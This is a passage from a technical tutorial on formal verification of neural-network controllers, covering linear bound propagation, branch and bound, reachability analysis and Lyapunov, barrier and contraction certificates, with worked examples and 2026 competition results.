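The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line goes through the origin, with a slope that the verifier can set.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version called CROWN that also handles curved activation functions such as tanh. CROWN starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight with its lower line. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats this step until only the inputs are left. For a network with more than 10,000 neurons, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core.

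In the two-ReLU form of the policy, the first ReLU has a negative weight, so an upper bound on u needs its lower line. With α = 1, that line is 0.4x + 0.4. The second ReLU has a positive weight, and its input runs from −1 to 0.2, so its upper line is 0.2(0.4x − 0.4 + 1)/1.2. Substituting both gives

u ≤ 0.4 − (0.4x + 0.4) + (0.4x + 0.6)/6 = −x/3 + 0.1.

Treating the clip as a single activation gives slightly tighter bounds. On [−1.5, 1.5], the best upper line touches the graph of the clip at x = −1.5 and x = 1, and the best lower line touches it at x = −1 and x = 1.5:

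0.32x − 0.08 ≤ clip(0.4x, −0.4, 0.4) ≤ 0.32x + 0.08

Since u is minus the clip, it always lies within 0.08 of −0.32x.

To answer a query, the verifier has to turn a line into a number. It writes the requirement as F(x) > 0 and computes a bound F(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b that holds on the whole box, where lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ hᵢ. A linear function is smallest at a corner of the box, and the sign of each aᵢ determines which one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the minimum as

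Σᵢ [max(aᵢ, 0) lᵢ + min(aᵢ, 0) hᵢ] + b.

If this number is positive, the requirement holds everywhere in the box. For the query about the limit, F(x) = 0.25 − (u + 0.4x). Substituting u ≤ −0.32x + 0.08 gives F(x) ≥ 0.17 − 0.08x. The coefficient of x is negative, so this lower bound is smallest at x = 1.5, where it equals 0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05. That proves u + 0.4x < 0.25, and the same calculation with the signs reversed proves u + 0.4x > −0.25.

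| Method | Range proved for u | Bound proved for the size of u + 0.4x |
|---|---|---|
| True values | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Intervals, two ReLUs | −0.6 to 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Intervals, clip | −0.4 to 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Linear bounds, two ReLUs | −0.6 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Linear bounds, clip | −0.56 to 0.56 | 0.2 |

On the clip, linear bounds give a wider range for u alone than intervals do. They are better when the requirement involves the action and the state together, as it does whenever the action feeds back into a plant.

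The backward pass resembles the computation of a saliency map. Li and colleagues compare it to backpropagation and say it takes about as long as computing one gradient. But the policy's gradient at x = 1.5 is 0 and describes only nearby states, whereas the slope of −0.32 has a margin of error of 0.08 that holds for every state from −1.5 to 1.5.

### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle a query, a verifier can split the box in two and bound each half separately. The lines fit more closely over a smaller range, and more of the ReLUs are always active or always inactive within each half.

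If the requirement is u < 0.5, intervals on the clip prove it at once, but the linear bounds prove only u ≤ 0.56. Splitting the box at x = 0 lets the linear bounds prove it too. For x from 0 to 1.5, the clip is at least 0.267x, so u is never positive. For x from −1.5 to 0, the lower line for the clip can be flat, at −0.4, which gives u ≤ 0.4. Both halves satisfy the requirement, so the whole box does. The slope of the lower line matters on the left half, because 0.4x is also a valid lower bound there but proves only u ≤ 0.6.

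The program α,β-CROWN automates both steps. The α stands for the adjustable slopes, which the program tunes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. The β refers to splitting on neurons instead of inputs. The program assumes that a ReLU is active in one branch and inactive in the other, and includes that assumption in each branch's bounds. Splitting on inputs suits networks with few inputs. Halving every input's range once gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

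Li and colleagues describe a procedure for control problems that first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds. If that is inconclusive, it starts splitting the set of states into boxes, each time along the input for which |aᵢ|(hᵢ − lᵢ) is largest, because that input loosens the bound most. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The procedure returns "verified" when no undecided box is left and "unknown" when time runs out.

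### What verifiers can do now

The best measure of what current verification programs can do is a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ran 13 programs on 3,373 queries in the main track. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University made in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

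The ACAS Xu networks are no longer a challenge. Three programs settled all 186 of the competition's queries about them within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and falsifying 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than 3 seconds for many of the queries. Some of this progress comes from faster hardware, since these programs ran on graphics processors. The competition also included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much as in the proof of NP-completeness, and four programs solved them all.

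A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 38 of 60 queries about six other image classifiers, which the organisers had chosen partly because earlier attempts were slow or had failed. Another network has only 275 parameters and comes from a proof that a drone controller is stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries about it, but no other program settled more than nine.

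Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs returned at least one wrong result or invalid counterexample in the main track, including one from α,β-CROWN. The rules make false proofs hard to catch, because a claimed proof counts as correct unless another program produces a valid counterexample. On 200 queries about vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, and α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The test's designers had removed nearly all the queries with known counterexamples, so it could hardly have exposed an unsound program. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring programs to output proofs that a separate checker could confirm.

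### One decision at many states

These methods cover every state in a set, but they check only one decision at each state. In the one-dimensional example, a verifier can prove that the policy pushes back as hard as it can for every x from 1 to 5, yet the trajectory starting at x = 2.5 breaks the limit |x| ≤ 5.

The same gap exists for ACAS Xu. A proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead does not establish that the turn it advises will avoid a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move over the following seconds. Katz and colleagues left that problem to future work. Solving it requires propagating the bounds on the action through the plant's equations to find every possible next state, then bounding the network's output again over those states.

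## How are all trajectories bounded over a fixed time?

A verifier that can bound a policy's actions over a set of states can also bound where the closed loop goes next. Forward reachability analysis repeats this calculation until it reaches the horizon. It begins with the set of starting states and alternates between the network and the plant:

1. Bound the policy's output over the current set of states.
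2. Use the plant's equations to find a set that contains every possible next state, for every action within those bounds and every disturbance that the assumptions allow.
3. Check the new set against the specification, then make it the current set.

The starting set contains every starting state by definition. If the current set contains every state the closed loop can be in, then the new set contains every state it can be in one step later, so by induction the sets include every reachable state at each step. Li and colleagues call this sequence of sets a forward reachable tube.

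A safety proof requires every set in the tube to avoid the unsafe set. A reach-avoid proof also requires the last set to lie entirely inside the goal. Because the sets are over-approximations, a failed check is inconclusive.

### Lost correlation

In the one-dimensional example, no trajectory starting between −1.5 and 1.5 comes near the limit of 5. The table gives the true largest |x| at each step and the bounds two methods compute for it.

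| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| Intervals | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.04 | 4.05 | 5.26 |
| Linear bounds | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.96 |

The interval method bounds 1.2x by 1.8 and u by 0.4 separately, so its upper bound on the next state is 2.2. But the plant would reach 2.2 only if x were 1.5 and the policy applied the action it uses when x is below −1. The method loses the correlation between state and action at this step and every later one, and the proof fails at step 4.

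Linear bounds keep the correlation between state and action. On this interval the action is always within 0.08 of −0.32x, so the next state is within 0.08 of 1.2x − 0.32x = 0.88x. At x = 1.5 the upper bound is 1.32 + 0.08 = 1.4, which is exact. Recomputing the lines for each new interval gives exact bounds at the later steps too.

With several state variables, correlations also exist between the variables and across time. After a second of driving, for example, the faster cars in a set are also farther ahead, but a box around the set includes fast cars that are far behind. *Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes two methods. **Concrete** reachability computes a box at each step and passes only that box to the next. **Symbolic** reachability bounds each later state by linear functions of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, which preserves the link between speed and position.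 It needs more computation, and *Closing the Loop* uses it to refine the result where concrete reachability is too loose.

### Wrapping

Boxes can grow even when the calculation inside each step is exact. For example, suppose a plant has two state variables and each step rotates the state by 45 degrees around the origin. An undamped spring does this in a plot of position against suitably scaled velocity. The starting set is the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1.

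After one step, the true set is a diamond whose corners are √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin. The smallest upright box around it is a square with sides √2 times as long as the original's. If the method keeps only this box, the next rotation produces a larger diamond, whose bounding box is larger still. After 10 steps the sides are (√2)¹⁰ = 32 times their original length. The true set after 10 steps is the original square, since ten turns of 45 degrees make one and a quarter full turns.

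This is called the wrapping effect. It cannot occur in the one-dimensional example because an interval is already a box, which is one reason linear bounds do so well there.

### Zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes

One remedy is to use shapes that can turn with the true set. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξₖgₖ, with each ξᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the vectors g₁, …, gₖ are called generators. The square above has its centre at the origin and the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). To rotate a zonotope, or apply any other linear map, one applies the map to the centre and to each generator. The result is exact, so ten rotations bring the square back to itself with no growth.

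The symbols ξᵢ also preserve correlations. In the one-dimensional example, the starting set is x = 1.5ξ₁. The linear bounds make the action u = −0.48ξ₁ + 0.08ξ₂, where ξ₂ stands for the unknown error of the bounds. The next state is then

1.2 · 1.5ξ₁ − 0.48ξ₁ + 0.08ξ₂ = 1.32ξ₁ + 0.08ξ₂,

which again is at most 1.4. The terms in ξ₁ partly cancel because state and action share the same symbol.

Every such error adds a generator, and a network with hundreds of neurons adds many at each step. Programs therefore merge the smallest generators into a box from time to time, which reintroduces a little wrapping.

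Zonotopes are also convex, so they contain the straight line between any two of their points. True reachable sets are often curved. For example, cars that steer by slightly different amounts spread out along an arc, and a convex set around the arc must include the space inside the bend. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) argues that convex sets are often too loose for the outputs of neural networks. It uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the symbols, such as ξ₁ξ₂ or ξ₁².

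Even a single neuron shows the benefit. Suppose a ReLU's input z ranges from −1 to 1. The best straight line, 0.5z + 0.25, is wrong by up to 0.25. The quadratic 0.5z² + 0.5z + 1/16 is wrong by at most 1/16, a quarter as much. Unlike a zonotope, a polynomial zonotope can represent the z² term and carry it through the rest of the network and into the plant.

### Taylor models

Most physical plants follow differential equations, and a digital controller typically holds its action constant until its next update. The plant calculation must then cover every instant between updates. Many programs use Taylor models for this. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, define a Taylor model as a polynomial together with an interval, the remainder, that covers the polynomial's worst error over a given domain. For angles θ between −0.5 and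 0.5 radians, for example,

sin θ = θ + e, with |e| ≤ 0.021.

Using θ − θ³/6 instead reduces the remainder to 0.0003. Taylor models support arithmetic. If p₁ and p₂ are the polynomials, I₁ and I₂ the remainders, and B₁ and B₂ intervals that contain all values of p₁ and p₂, the product has the polynomial p₁p₂ and the remainder

B₁I₂ + B₂I₁ + I₁I₂.

Remainders therefore accumulate over a long calculation.

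To follow a differential equation ẋ = f(x), a program guesses a Taylor model for the trajectory and tests it against the integral form of the equation:

x(τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(x(s)) ds

For ẋ = −x with |x₀| ≤ 1 and a time step of 0.1, suppose the program guesses that the trajectory stays within ε of the polynomial x₀ − x₀τ. Substituting any curve within ε of this polynomial into the right-hand side and integrating from x₀ gives a curve within 0.005 + 0.1ε of the polynomial. For ε = 0.01, the new bound is 0.006, which is smaller than the guess, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true trajectory lies within the guessed bound. For ε = 0.005, the new bound is 0.0055, which is larger than the guess, so the program has to try again with a larger ε.

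Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, combine this procedure with linear bounds on the network. At each control update, they compute linear bounds on the action, add the action to the state variables with a rate of change of zero, and follow the plant through many small time steps until the next update. They require the upper and lower lines to have the same slope, as the bounds −0.32x ± 0.08 do, because the network's output is then itself a linear Taylor model. The method keeps track of how the action depends on the state throughout, and it never has to enclose the state in a box before bounding the network.

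### Splitting the starting set

Branch and bound works for tubes too: a program divides the starting set into pieces and computes a tube for each.

How much splitting helps depends on the method. In the one-dimensional example, interval arithmetic fails at step 4. Splitting the starting set in two delays the failure to step 5, and splitting it into four delays it to step 7. Where the policy responds to x, the true set shrinks to 0.8 times its width at each step, but interval arithmetic multiplies the width by 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. The bound on a half-width piece therefore grows back to the original width within two steps, so repeated halving is a poor substitute for linear bounds.

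Shen and Chou found larger gains with their tighter method. Splitting one starting set into 8 pieces reduced the computed volume from 91.9 to 27.6. The running time rose only from 2 to 5 milliseconds because a graphics processor processed the pieces at the same time. But the number of pieces multiplies with each dimension, as it does when splitting a network's inputs, so programs usually split only the variables that matter most.

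### Working backwards

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe set and computes the states that lead into it. The closed loop is safe if none of these states is in the starting set.

In the one-dimensional example, a state above 1 moves to 1.2x − 0.4. It exceeds 5 after one step if x is above 4.5, and after two steps if x is above 4.08. Going back k steps puts the boundary at

2 + 3/1.2ᵏ,

which is 2.48 for k = 10. The trajectory from 2.5 starts just beyond this boundary and does break the limit at step 10. One backward calculation thus answers the question for every starting set at once: those within |x| ≤ 2.48 are safe for 10 steps and all others are not.

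The backward direction is much harder for real networks because a policy can return the same action in many states, so it cannot simply be run in reverse. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm solves the problem directly, and instead computes a box that contains every state that can reach the target in one step. To set the box's limits, an optimiser searches for the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the next state can still land in the target.

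Such an over-approximation suits an unsafe target because it misses no dangerous state. A goal requires an under-approximation, a set in which every state is certain to reach the goal. To find one, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* looks for the largest part of the box whose forward over-approximation lies entirely inside the goal. Loose forward bounds make this set too small. In the one-dimensional example, every state with |x| ≤ 0.625 reaches the goal |x| ≤ 0.5 in one step. Linear bounds confirm all of these states, but intervals, which multiply the radius by 1.6, confirm only those with |x| ≤ 0.3125.

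A proof can also work forward from the initial states and backward from the goal. The proof is complete if the forward set after some number of steps lies inside a set from which the system is certain to reach the goal. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the two directions in a single verifier.

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) generally prefer forward analysis for plain safety questions. The starting set is usually small, whereas their backward method has to begin with the whole region of states that the plant might occupy. They find backward sets most useful after a proof has failed, because these sets show which starting states are responsible for the failure. An engineer can then run the closed loop from one of those states to get an actual unsafe trajectory.

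### What current programs can prove

The 2026 ARCH-COMP competition ran four programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on the same server and on 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant, but for the network CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. The table shows some of Sasaki and colleagues' results, with times in seconds.

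| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.5 |
| Cart on a spring stays in range | verified, 9.0 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 66 |
| Steering a car to a goal | verified, 8.0 | verified, 10.5 | verified, 7.1 |
| Airplane stays in range | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | falsified, 1.9 |
| Quadrotor reaches a height and holds it | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | unknown |
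| Navigation, standard controller | verified, 412 | verified, 135 | unknown |
| Navigation, controller trained with sets | verified, 2.3 | verified, 22 | verified, 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | no result | unknown |

The same task can take one program half a minute and another an hour. For the quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter modeled with twelve state variables, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the specification only after shrinking the range of each of the six uncertain variables to a hundredth, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. But no program was best on every task, and JuliaReach was the fastest of the three on car following. The times also depend on settings such as the number of pieces, which the teams tuned for each task.

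The fourth program, immrax, has results for six variants and was often very fast, taking 0.12 seconds for car following. It models a controller that reacts continuously, so its results apply to slightly different closed loops. Its result on attitude control, which involves turning a rigid body such as a satellite, is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues mark the task as falsified in their table of immrax results but write in the text that immrax verified it.

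Small margins often cause difficulty. In the steering task, simulated cars reach the goal only at the last moment. JuliaReach had to compute the reachable set at exactly 10 seconds, because the set for the whole final time interval would also have included states from before the cars reached the goal.

Spacecraft docking, which no program has solved in full, also has a small margin. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 + 0.002054d, where d is its distance from the target. The nearest starting positions are 99 metres away, where the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the fastest starting speed is 0.396. The speed can therefore start within 2% of the limit, so even a slight over-approximation makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved, which lowers the fastest starting speed to 0.198. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to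 the curved boundary of this specification, the only one of its kind in the competition. Loose reachable sets also contribute, since CORA's set grew explosively while the simulated trajectories stayed well behaved.

In the CartPole task, a cart must balance a pole and bring it to rest in the middle of a rail. CORA verified it in 227 seconds, but only after reducing the radius of the starting set to 40% in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 control steps, compared with at most 50 in the other tasks. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the sets looser, since every step adds some error. The specification is also demanding, as it requires the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular speed to all be within 0.001 of zero from the eighth second on.

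Another task answers the kind of question that the proofs about ACAS Xu left open. VerticalCAS, a related system of nine networks, tells a pilot once per second whether to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another one and is descending towards it. For the next 10 seconds it must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft. Each advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration, and the programs fixed a rule for that choice. CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on every verdict:

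| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle acceleration | Pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

Each verdict took less than half a second. The falsified cases are real violations in the model, because the pilot can act that way. The verified cases cover less than the original specification, which allows any permitted acceleration at every step. Moving closer now may trigger a stronger advisory later, so the rule in the right-hand column may not be the most dangerous behaviour over 10 seconds.

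The verdicts have hardly changed since the 2025 competition, which used the same 12 benchmarks. JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote some of its libraries, and its time for the cart on a spring fell from 232 to 66 seconds. The networks remain small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tools that verify a network by itself can handle some image classifiers with more than a hundred million parameters. In a closed loop, however, the tool must bound the network again at every control step, and any looseness in one step enlarges the set it has to bound in the next.

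### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, so comparing them shows how much training affects verification. The standard controller learned from individual states by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the other, training replaced each state with a small set of states around it, passed the set through the network, and adjusted the weights according to the resulting set of outputs. This favours networks that respond similarly to similar states.

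CORA verified the set-trained controller 181 times faster than the standard one, for which it had to split the starting set repeatedly. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the set-trained controller and needed 25 pieces instead of 640. JuliaReach could not verify the standard controller. The comparison covers only one pair of networks on one task, but the set-trained controller was easier to verify with all three programs, which use different methods.

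Shen and Chou go further and train on the reachable tube itself. Their program consists entirely of operations that have derivatives, so gradient descent can find out how each weight affects the size of the tube. They add a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = error + λ log(1 + V)

Here V is the sum of the widths of the computed sets over all steps and state variables, and λ weights the penalty. The logarithm keeps very large tubes from dominating training. The sets can still grow large enough early in training to make learning unstable, so Shen and Chou begin with one-step tubes and gradually lengthen the horizon.

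In tests on a quadrotor and on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, with 1,000 random starting sets, networks trained with the penalty had much smaller reachable tubes and were only slightly less accurate. A small tube can still be unsafe, because all its trajectories could hit the same obstacle. The penalty makes a safe policy easier to prove safe, but the specification still has to be checked separately.

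The same speed makes reachable tubes usable while a robot is running. Shen and Chou's planner computes a tube for each of many possible action sequences and penalises those whose tubes are large or touch an unsafe region. It ran about 10 times per second on a real robot arm. In simulations with large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner that used ordinary models and evaluated only the predicted trajectory. With small disturbances, there was little difference.

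### Controllers with memory and controllers that plan

Most of the methods above assume a feedforward network, whose action depends only on its current input. A recurrent network's action also depends on a memory that it updates at each step. Two starting states can lead to the same current state with different memories and therefore different actions. A method that bounds the state and the memory separately loses the correlation between them.

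Zhang and Xu solve this by computing sets of pairs, each with a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. When they combine the network's memory with its current input, they keep only combinations that come from the same starting state. Restricting the starting states of the pairs gives the forward reachable set, and restricting the final states gives the backward reachable set.

They represent the pairs as hybrid zonotopes, in which some of the symbols can take only the values −1 and 1. Such a symbol can switch a ReLU between active and inactive, so the sets are exact even when they consist of several separate pieces. However, every ReLU whose state is uncertain adds another two-valued symbol, and checking whether a set touches the unsafe region requires solving a mixed-integer program. To limit the computation, the user can set a maximum number of two-valued symbols. The method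 then treats only some of the uncertain ReLUs exactly and replaces the others with triangles. If a ReLU's input runs from α < 0 to β > 0, the triangle around its graph has area −αβ/2. The method treats the ReLUs with the largest areas exactly, because approximating them would do the most damage to accuracy.

The small demonstration uses two carts connected by springs as the plant, and recurrent networks with 4 and 8 memory units to approximate the plant and its controller. Over 5 steps, the number of uncertain ReLUs rose from 3 to 9, so exact sets were still practical to compute. A larger network or a longer horizon would need many more symbols.

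Le and colleagues treat a controller that has no trained policy. At each control step, it plans several actions ahead by running a few rounds of gradient descent on a cost function, then carries out the first action. Verification matters here because a few rounds may not find the best plan. They add the planned actions to the state and treat each round of gradient descent as one more step of the closed loop. For a cart that balances a pole, 5 seconds of operation contain 50 control steps with 8 rounds each, or 400 extra steps to bound. The formula for a single gradient has 31,158 terms in its numerator. To keep the sets tight, they use shrink wrapping, which absorbs a large remainder into the polynomial part of a Taylor model. This let them verify that, from a range of starting states, the cart and a simplified quadrotor end up in a small box around their target.

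### Larger plants and longer horizons

Plants with many state variables are less of an obstacle than they were. Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for six quadrotors coupled as if by springs, a system with 72 state variables, over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. This took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. To measure how loose the sets were, they simulated 100,000 random trajectories. In the position variables, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large as the region the simulations covered. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the sets may be tighter than this figure suggests.

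The structure of the plant affects the width of the bounds more than its size does. On a robot arm with 10 joints and 40 state variables, the bounds on the hand's position were about twice as wide as the simulated range in each direction, because uncertainty in the first joints carries over to everything beyond them. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced the widths to about 1.5 times the simulated range.

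Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon for a quadrotor controller to five times its original length, the method returned sets of infinite size in 42% of the tests. In the rest, the sets' median volume was 18.6 times that of the simulated region. Splitting the three orientation angles into 8 pieces reduced these figures to 24% and 6.2. A longer horizon always requires more steps, and even a tight tube does not bound the closed loop's behavior after the last step.

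## How can safety be proved for all time?

A reachable tube covers a fixed number of steps, so a longer guarantee needs a longer tube. A certificate avoids this by using a function that gives each state a number, chosen so that no step of the closed loop can take the state from below a certain level to above it. A state that starts below the level is still below it after one step, so the same condition applies to the next step and every step after that. Checking a single step from every state below the level therefore covers all time.

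### Lyapunov functions

The oldest certificates, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced in 1892, prove stability. A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Write F(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives conditions for a box around the equilibrium x* and a level ρ:

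- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state.
- If x is in the box and V(x) < ρ, then V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1.
- If x is in the box and V(x) < ρ, then F(x) is also in the box.

The proof is short. Suppose x(0) is in the box and V(x(0)) < ρ. Then x(1) is in the box too, and V(x(1)) is smaller still, so the same conditions apply to x(1). After t steps,

V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x(0)),

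which tends to 0. Only the equilibrium has V = 0, so if V is continuous, the state approaches the equilibrium. The states in the box with V < ρ therefore belong to the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

For the one-dimensional example, take V(x) = x². One step changes V by

−0.36x² if |x| ≤ 1
0.2(|x| − 2)(2.2|x| − 0.4) if |x| > 1.

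At x = 1.5, V falls by 0.29. At x = 2 it stays the same, and at x = 2.5 it rises by 0.51. V falls at every state between −2 and 2 except 0, where it is already zero. The proof also requires V to fall by at least a fixed fraction κ, but the fraction by which V actually falls shrinks towards 0 as |x| approaches 2. With κ = 0.02, the conditions hold for |x| up to 1.9. A smaller κ extends this interval, and every state strictly between −2 and 2 lies in the interval for some κ. Every trajectory that starts strictly between −2 and 2 therefore converges to 0.

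A state that starts at 2 or −2 never moves, so it is safe but does not converge. A state that starts further out eventually violates the limit |x| ≤ 5. The exact safe region for unlimited time is therefore [−2, 2].

A network verifier can check these conditions by treating the policy, the plant and V as one function. It checks whether every x in the box either has V(x) ≥ ρ or satisfies the conditions on F(x). This check does not involve the time horizon.

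For a plant that follows a differential equation ẋ = f(x), the rate of change of V, which is ∇V(x)·f(x), must be negative. This is hard to verify close to the equilibrium, where V and its rate are both nearly zero and even slightly loose bounds can give the wrong sign. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) addresses this problem for a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The SMT solver dReal proves the Lyapunov conditions over a region of states. In a small neighborhood of the equilibrium, a linear approximation of the closed loop is enough. Its eigenvalues all have real parts of −7.48 or less, so small deviations die out.

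### Barrier functions

Safety requires less than stability, because the state need not converge to anything. A barrier function B satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

A trajectory starts with B ≤ 0 and, by the last condition, keeps B ≤ 0 at every later step, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the one-dimensional example, B(x) = x² − 4 works for any starting set inside [−2, 2]. V does not fall at x = 2, but B still works there because it only has to stay at or below zero. The function x² − 9 fails, although 3 is well below the limit of 5, because the state 3 moves to 3.2, where the function is positive.

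In continuous time, checking the boundary where B = 0 is enough. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) requires B to be strictly decreasing along trajectories there. A trajectory therefore cannot become unsafe, because it would have to cross this boundary with B rising.

Every safe discrete-time system has a barrier function, such as the function B that is 0 at every state that some trajectory reaches and 1 everywhere else. But writing down this function requires already knowing the reachable states. The practical problem is to find a barrier simple enough for a verifier to check, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe.

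A simple function B can be enough to prove safety if the condition on it covers several steps instead of one. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, define a K-inductive barrier, which requires B to stay below the level only after K consecutive steps below it. Consider the plant from the discussion of wrapping, which rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step, and let B be the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. The corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.41), so B can rise from 1 to 1.41, and no level gives an ordinary barrier. But two steps rotate the state by 90 degrees, which returns B to its original value, so if B is at most 1 at two consecutive steps, it is at most 1 forever. Experiments with neural networks in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) also found such certificates where the search for ordinary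 ones failed.

### Contraction metrics

A contraction certificate compares two trajectories, rather than one trajectory with a fixed level. If each step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most q < 1, then after t steps the distance is at most qᵗ times its initial value. All trajectories therefore converge towards one another, and engineers do not have to specify the trajectory they converge to. This suits tasks such as walking, in which the robot never comes to rest.

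The ordinary distance often fails this test even when trajectories converge. A contraction metric replaces it with a distance that depends on where the states are. Under this metric, a tiny displacement δ at state x has squared length δᵀM(x)δ, where the matrix M(x) must be positive definite so that this length is positive for every nonzero δ.

In the one-dimensional example, the states 1.5 and 1.6 move to 1.4 and 1.52, so the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.12. Suppose instead that lengths near x count 1/(2 − |x|)² times as much, so that gaps near ±2 count as longer. The weighted distance from 1.5 to 1.6 is

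1/(2 − 1.6) − 1/(2 − 1.5) = 0.5.

After the step, the weighted distance is 1/0.48 − 1/0.6 ≈ 0.417, which is smaller by a factor of 1.2. Every step shrinks every weighted distance by at least this factor if both states are strictly between −2 and 2. The metric therefore proves convergence on the same open interval as V = x².

Contraction conditions are usually matrix inequalities, which network verifiers do not accept. The tutorial by Li and colleagues rewrites the discrete-time condition as a comparison of distances between x and x + δ, for all small δ. This is an ordinary inequality between numbers. It does not require the closed loop to be differentiable, so it also works for ReLU networks.

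### Searching with counterexamples

For large systems, researchers usually train a neural network to be the certificate, often together with the policy. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a learner proposes a certificate that satisfies the conditions at sample states, and a verifier looks for a state where the certificate violates them. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and tries again. The process ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

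In the one-dimensional example, suppose the learner proposes V = x² for all states with |x| < 3. The verifier might return x = 2.5, where V rises. Changing the policy cannot fix this, because the policy already applies the maximum control there. The learner has to shrink the region, and further counterexamples will force it to keep shrinking the region until it lies inside (−2, 2).

The guarantee depends on what checks the final candidate. Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia use a similar loop to learn policies in *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties* (2019). When the checker finds a bad trajectory, a slower planning program supplies a set of acceptable actions at a state where the policy went wrong. They prove that the final policy is correct if the checker is a true verifier. In their experiments, however, they used falsification, and after a million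 or more failed attempts to find a violation, they concluded only that the policy "likely satisfies" the specification.

A network's design can guarantee some of the conditions, which leaves less to check. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses network designs that guarantee the Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, so the verifier has to prove only that V falls.

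### Training on the verifier's bounds

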